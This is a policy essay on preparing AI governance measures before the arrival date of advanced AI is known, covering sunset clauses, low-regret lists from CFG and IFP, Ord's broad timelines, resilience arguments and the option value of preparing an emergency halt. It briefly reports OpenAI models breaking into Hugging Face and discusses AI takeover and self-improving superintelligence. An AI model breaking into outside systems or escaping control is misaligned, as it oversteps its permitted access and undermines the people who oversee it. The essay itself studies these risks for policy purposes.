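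The same difficulty arises between countries. The AI Futures Project would let the United States relax its limits if China accelerated. In August it estimated that the United States led by about four to eight months, and that China would need roughly a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because China relies partly on copying their work. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is less worried, because the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI. Companies that want looser rules have a reason to exaggerate Chinese progress, so intelligence agencies would be a better source than developers on whether China has accelerated.

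A sunset clause loosens a rule automatically by ending it on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. This is useful on a long timeline because it forces legislators to reconsider a law that may have outlived its purpose. On a short timeline, the law could expire during a takeoff for reasons unrelated to AI. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects American companies that share information about cyberattacks, lapsed at the end of September 2025 during a budget dispute. Congress took about six weeks to revive it.

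Legislators could make a rule's expiry depend on evidence as well as the date. A limit on pace might end after five years only if an independent body found that AI research had not accelerated in the previous two years. Emergency orders need to expire much sooner, as in Anthropic's option of letting them lapse unless a court upholds them. The duty to report new models should continue after an order lapses, so that the government can see whether the order ended too soon.

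## Choosing what to enact before the timeline is known

Some AI policies are worth having whenever advanced AI arrives, but they may be too weak if it arrives soon. In March 2025, in issue 405 of his newsletter *Import AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark listed four policies he had promoted because they would help on any timeline: outside testing of AI models, government monitoring of AI's effects on the economy, investment in chip factories and electricity, and better security at frontier developers. But he increasingly worried that powerful AI might arrive in late 2026 or 2027, in which case he thought these policies would "almost certainly not" be enough.

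The bolder policies he considered would be damaging mistakes if timelines turned out to be long. Compulsory testing before release would slow development and could provoke a backlash like the one against California's vetoed bill in 2024. Security tight enough to stop insiders would make AI companies unpleasant places to work, and the companies might relax it after a while. Public demonstrations of how people could misuse AI might persuade politicians, but they could also give criminals ideas. If the predicted harm never came, people would pay less attention to the next warning.

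Clark's original four policies are low-regret, meaning that they have few downsides or bring other benefits if the feared future does not come. A low-regret policy can become a gamble when it is made stronger. For example, Clark wanted better security on any timeline and hesitated only over the extreme version. According to IFP, he has since suggested that he would support managing the pace of AI development.

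### Planning for many possible dates

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks planners should stop arguing about whether timelines are short or long. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, he gives 2038 as his median for transformative AI, with an 80% interval of three to 100 years. He means AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. He argues that everyone's forecast should be roughly this broad, because well-informed experts disagree and most are very unsure themselves.

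Ord warns ministers against choosing whichever date suits them just because the evidence doesn't rule it out. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and plans as if it won't. Waiting for certainty is no better, because the uncertainty will probably last until AI is already transforming the world, and by then only crude responses will be left.

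Ord divided one of Kokotajlo's forecasts by American presidential term to show how much uncertainty is lost when a forecast is reduced to a single date. In that forecast, transformative AI had a 28% chance of arriving in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. A government that prepared only for the most likely term would therefore have a 65% chance of being unprepared, and an institution that became useful in January 2033 would have a 63% chance of being too late. Ord himself puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at only one in five, so by his estimate a five-year project keeps about 80% of its value.

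He recommends that governments prepare for an early arrival somewhat more than its probability alone would justify, because they will be least ready then. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be preparing too much for an early arrival and neglecting projects that take five years or more. He therefore considers the whole portfolio of work across many people and organisations.

In the podcast interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord says it is a mistake to choose the plan that minimises regret instead of the one that maximises impact. Minimising regret can go wrong when several organisations share the work. Suppose two ministries can each prepare for early AI, prepare for late AI or compromise. Preparing for the right date earns 10 points, preparing for the wrong date earns none, and compromising earns 4 either way. If each ministry minimised its own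 largest regret, both would compromise and earn 8 points in total. If one prepared for early AI and the other for late AI, they would earn 10 whenever it arrived. A legislature can divide its efforts similarly by passing separate measures for early and late arrival.

### Forty options and five futures

*AI Preparedness* (2026), by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, looks for measures that would help Europe in very different futures. It uses the five futures that Özcan, Juijn and colleagues described in 2025. In Plateau, progress slows and AI spreads widely. In Big AI, a few companies dominate. In Arms Race, rivalry between the United States and China takes priority over safety. In Diplomacy, an accident or strong evidence of danger leads governments to cooperate. In Takeoff, AI automates its own development.

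CFG built these futures from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. The staff started with the 512 possible combinations of answers and discarded those they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, including arms races without automated AI research. They then grouped the rest and consulted outside experts. They considered asking whether takeoff would last less than a month, but left that question out. The five futures therefore do not vary the arrival date and takeoff speed separately, and a policy could do well in all of them without being tested against a takeoff in 2027.

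Seven staff members independently assessed over forty options. They scored each from 1 to 3 for urgency, difficulty and how easily it could win political support, and judged how it would perform in each future. They also stated their overall confidence in each option and voted for their ten favourites. CFG kept twenty options that did well across the futures, giving extra weight to those with high confidence and many votes. If three or more evaluators saw serious risks in an option in particular futures, CFG flagged it as potentially controversial but did not automatically reject it.

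One of the twenty proposals is technology for verifying what AI developers are doing, such as records that nobody can secretly alter and hardware that reports where chips are.

| Future | CFG's judgement of verification technology |
|---|---|
| Plateau | Less urgent, but useful to have if conditions change |
| Big AI | Moderately useful for enforcing competition policy |
| Arms Race | Essential, because the rivals do not trust each other |
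| Diplomacy | Essential for checking that countries keep agreements |
| Takeoff | Important as an objective record when people can no longer judge AI's work |

These judgements concern how useful the technology would be once it worked. CFG expects it to need years of investment, and to succeed only if both the United States and China accept it. It would probably not be ready for a takeoff in 2027. CFG points out that nobody can build such capacity during a takeoff, but does not separately score whether an option would be ready in time.

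CFG says it preferred robust, tractable options to those that suit only one future or face strong political opposition. It made exceptions, such as a unified European capital market, which it rates as urgent but politically difficult. Even so, a measure needed only in Takeoff would probably have been left off the list, however badly it was needed there. None of the twenty measures would require developers to get approval before using or releasing a model.

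The choice of goal matters too. CFG looked for options that strengthen Europe's position, so it recommends special zones for building data centres. Someone who mainly fears a takeoff might consider the extra computing power a danger. CFG accepts that its scores rest on subjective judgement. It also warns governments against enacting only some of the options, because they depend on one another. It concedes that its scoring did not capture those connections.

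### Twenty-three measures and five criteria

IFP began with a narrower problem, the automation of AI research, and set five criteria for any measure. The measure should:

- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated research and its dangers prove unlikely;
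- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse.

IFP then proposed 23 measures, one of which would give CAISI, the government's testing centre, at least $84 million a year. The funding would not restrict anyone, so it easily meets the criteria about targeting and about existing AI. CAISI's staff would also help other agencies with cyberattacks and biological risks, which is useful on any timeline. Careful companies should not suffer and could gain, because IFP wants CAISI to subsidise computing power for safety teams.

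The danger of misuse is harder to dismiss. CAISI would have no power to block a model, but IFP wants it to have staff inside AI companies, contracts with those companies and direct access to senior officials. A president could use all of these to help friendly companies. The risk is much smaller than a licensing agency would create, but it would grow if Congress later gave CAISI more power.

IFP calls the budget a minimum and expects that managing a response to automated research would take substantially more. The money might also come too late. CFG found that people hired from industry in Europe can wait 6 to 18 months for security clearance. If Congress provided the money in January 2027 and clearances took as long in the United States, even staff hired immediately might not start classified work until between July 2027 and July 2028.

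People also disagree about which measures are low-regret. IFP's list includes tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, to extend the American lead. Ord thinks that by 2035 export controls may have backfired, because they will have given China 13 years to build its own chip industry. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project, Marsh reports that the group's staff disagree about whether export controls are good or bad. A longer American lead might make China willing to negotiate, but it might also convince the United States that it doesn't need a deal.

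### What the lists leave out

A measure that has to look sensible even if nothing happens will usually be mild. Neither list contains a measure that would force a company to stop using a dangerous model. IFP wants CAISI to write guidelines for a rapid acceleration, but does not ask anyone to commit to following them. Scoring measures across futures can also favor mild ones. If the scores are simply added up, a measure that scores 3 in each of five futures beats one that scores 10 in Takeoff and 0 in the others, even if only the second would prevent a disaster.

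However, not everyone with short timelines demands drastic measures. Marsh recommends a register of AI chips, a joint committee of Congress that could subpoena AI company leaders, and a plan for converting data centres to run approved models but not train new ones. He wants to start early because some measures take a long time to prepare and because an agreement with China gets harder to verify as the world's stock of chips grows. He was writing in 2025 about priorities for the next two or three years, well before Lifland called for a pause.

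### Resilience instead of emergency powers

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that drastic interventions designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence will make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. In slides on the same work, Narayanan says that many such defences require concentrating power in companies and governments, and would make society less resilient.

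*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) describes a measure as extraordinary if it acts against harm that has not yet happened, restricts people other than those who would do the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be. A president who used emergency powers to ban a model because criminals might misuse it would be doing all three. A duty to report past incidents, passed by a legislature, has hardly any of these features. The point about restricting innocent people applies better to misuse than to loss of control, since OpenAI, for example, was not an innocent party when its own models broke into Hugging Face.

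Their practical objection is that restrictions on dangerous AI would keep expanding. Nuclear controls could rely on enriched uranium being hard to obtain, but the techniques for building AI are well known, and models with published weights are only months behind the best closed ones. A government that wanted to keep a capability from criminals would therefore have to control published models, then perhaps customers' access to closed ones.

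Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They recommend rewards for people who report software flaws, AI-assisted security testing for hospitals, schools and power grids, and better screening of orders for synthetic biology. These defences help whether or not an attacker uses AI.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) adds that resilience could give a country an economic advantage. Suppose one country gains 100 a year from advanced AI but loses 40 to accidents and misuse. Another adopts the same AI two years later and loses only 10. The second country's total net gain equals the first's six years after the first country adopts the AI, and is larger from then on. Jackson is most interested in futures between abundance and catastrophe, in which AI accidents are common but survivable.

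Resilience has two weaknesses in a fast takeoff. It requires many agencies and private organisations to work together, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government is bad at organising this. It also may not help against an AI far more capable than the defenders. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will start improving itself in a loop, and that the resulting models will overturn assumptions about what AI cannot do. Securing hospital computers is worthwhile on any timeline, but it would do little against a superintelligence that controlled a company's data centres.

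The two camps still agree on several policies. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025), Kapoor, Narayanan and three *AI 2027* authors all supported independent audits, stronger whistleblower protection, more technical expertise in government and efforts to detect a secret intelligence explosion. They also all thought that AI able to do virtually everything people can would probably not arrive before 2029. A year later, the AI Futures Project's forecasters thought such AI might well arrive before 2028, but the policies both camps had supported did not depend on the earlier forecast.

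### How much weight to give an early arrival

How much effort to put into each timeline depends on leverage as well as probability. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) defines *leverage* as how much good an effort would do if a particular timeline turned out to be right. Efforts may have more leverage if advanced AI arrives early, because fewer people will have worked on the problem and AI is more likely to take over. Ord told Wiblin in a podcast interview that work on short timelines is also more concrete.

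On the other hand, people can achieve more in a decade than in a year. Forethought estimates that effective altruism, a movement that funds much of the work on AI risk, has grown by 10 to 25% a year. If that continued from 2027 to 2035, its resources would grow two- to sixfold. Takeoff would probably also be slower on a longer timeline, giving institutions more time to respond.

Forethought estimates that if humanity avoids an AI takeover, its future will be worth 30 to 50% more if automated AI research arrives in 2035 rather than 2027. The main reason is that an early arrival carries a greater risk of extreme concentration of power. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline would therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points on the 2027 timeline. Forethought thinks that researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well achieve the larger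 cut, while money probably does more good on the 2035 timeline. It calls these findings rough.

The order in which a legislature passes AI measures may matter more than the choice between them. Suppose it can pass one a year. An emergency measure would cut the risk of disaster by 2 percentage points, but only if AI arrives early and the measure is passed first. A new institution would cut the risk by 5 points, but only if AI arrives late. If the legislature could pass only one, it should choose the emergency measure only if the chance of an early arrival exceeds 71%. If it can pass both, and starting the institution a year later reduces its benefit by 10%, it should pass the emergency measure first whenever that chance exceeds 20%.

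This is the best argument for giving short timelines extra weight, but it assumes that the institution can be delayed without loss. If the institution would have grown by 25% in the lost year, the delay leaves it a fifth smaller than it would have been, and the threshold rises from 20% to 33%.

### Reversible measures and early options

A government can take more risks with measures that it can undo. But ending a measure does not always undo its effects.

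| Measure | Can the government end it? | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report incidents | Yes | Useful records |
| Short pause in training | Yes | A delay to later models |
| Chip export controls | Yes | A stronger foreign chip industry |
| Special zones for data centres | Yes, for new building | The data centres and their chips |
| Emergency licensing powers | Yes, if legislators agree | Officials and companies that want to keep them |
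| Demonstration of a new way to misuse AI | No | Knowledge that criminals can use |

Governments have expanded their powers in response to new technologies, and the public has sometimes accepted the expansion and sometimes seen it reversed. Kapoor and Narayanan recount how the US government restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some, until court rulings and executive action rolled the restrictions back. By contrast, after terrorists began using dynamite, the public accepted an expansion of government surveillance. An emergency AI law could be rolled back or could last, so an expiry date is valuable but does not guarantee that the powers will end.

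Delay can be irreversible too. If governments wait five years to count AI chips, they will have many more to find. This is a reason to make preparations that let a government act quickly later without committing it to act. IFP wants the United States to help build a data centre where outsiders can verify all the computing, along with places to test verification hardware. Marsh's plan for converting data centres would need working equipment, trials at small sites and a few thousand trained installers and auditors. After conversion, companies could still earn money by running existing models, so they would have less reason to resist than if the government unplugged their chips.

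Preparing for an emergency halt can be better than halting immediately or doing nothing, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a halt has a value of 100 points if a dangerous takeoff is coming and −60 if it isn't. If the chance of a takeoff is 30%, an immediate halt has an expected value of −12, which is worse than doing nothing. Now suppose preparations with a value of −5 would let the government wait for a warning before halting. The warning comes in time for 70% of takeoffs, but it also comes in 10% of futures without a takeoff. Preparing and waiting then has an expected value of about 12.

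On these numbers, preparing is the best choice if the chance of a takeoff is between 14% and 58%. Above that range, the government should halt development immediately, and below it, preparing is not worthwhile. If the warning comes in time for only 30% of takeoffs, the range shrinks to between 31% and 40%. An option is therefore worth much less if companies can hide what their internal models do. Reporting rules and whistleblower protection increase its value.

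Legislators should consider the risk of misuse when they assess an option. Trained auditors and tested equipment give a president little new power until Congress authorises their use, whereas a standing power to halt models is open to abuse from the first day. Kapoor and Narayanan want people who propose extraordinary measures to say where they would stop. Legislators could set such limits when they create an option, by stating which models it covers and what evidence would justify using it.

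Options also have to be maintained. Equipment designed for the chips of 2027 may not fit those of 2040, and trained installers will find other jobs. If the preparations in the example took 5 points every year, the total over 20 years would be 100, as much as a successful halt is worth. A government that expected a long wait could keep the designs and a small expert team, and train the installers only when AI research started to speed up, provided it could train them before the takeoff was over.
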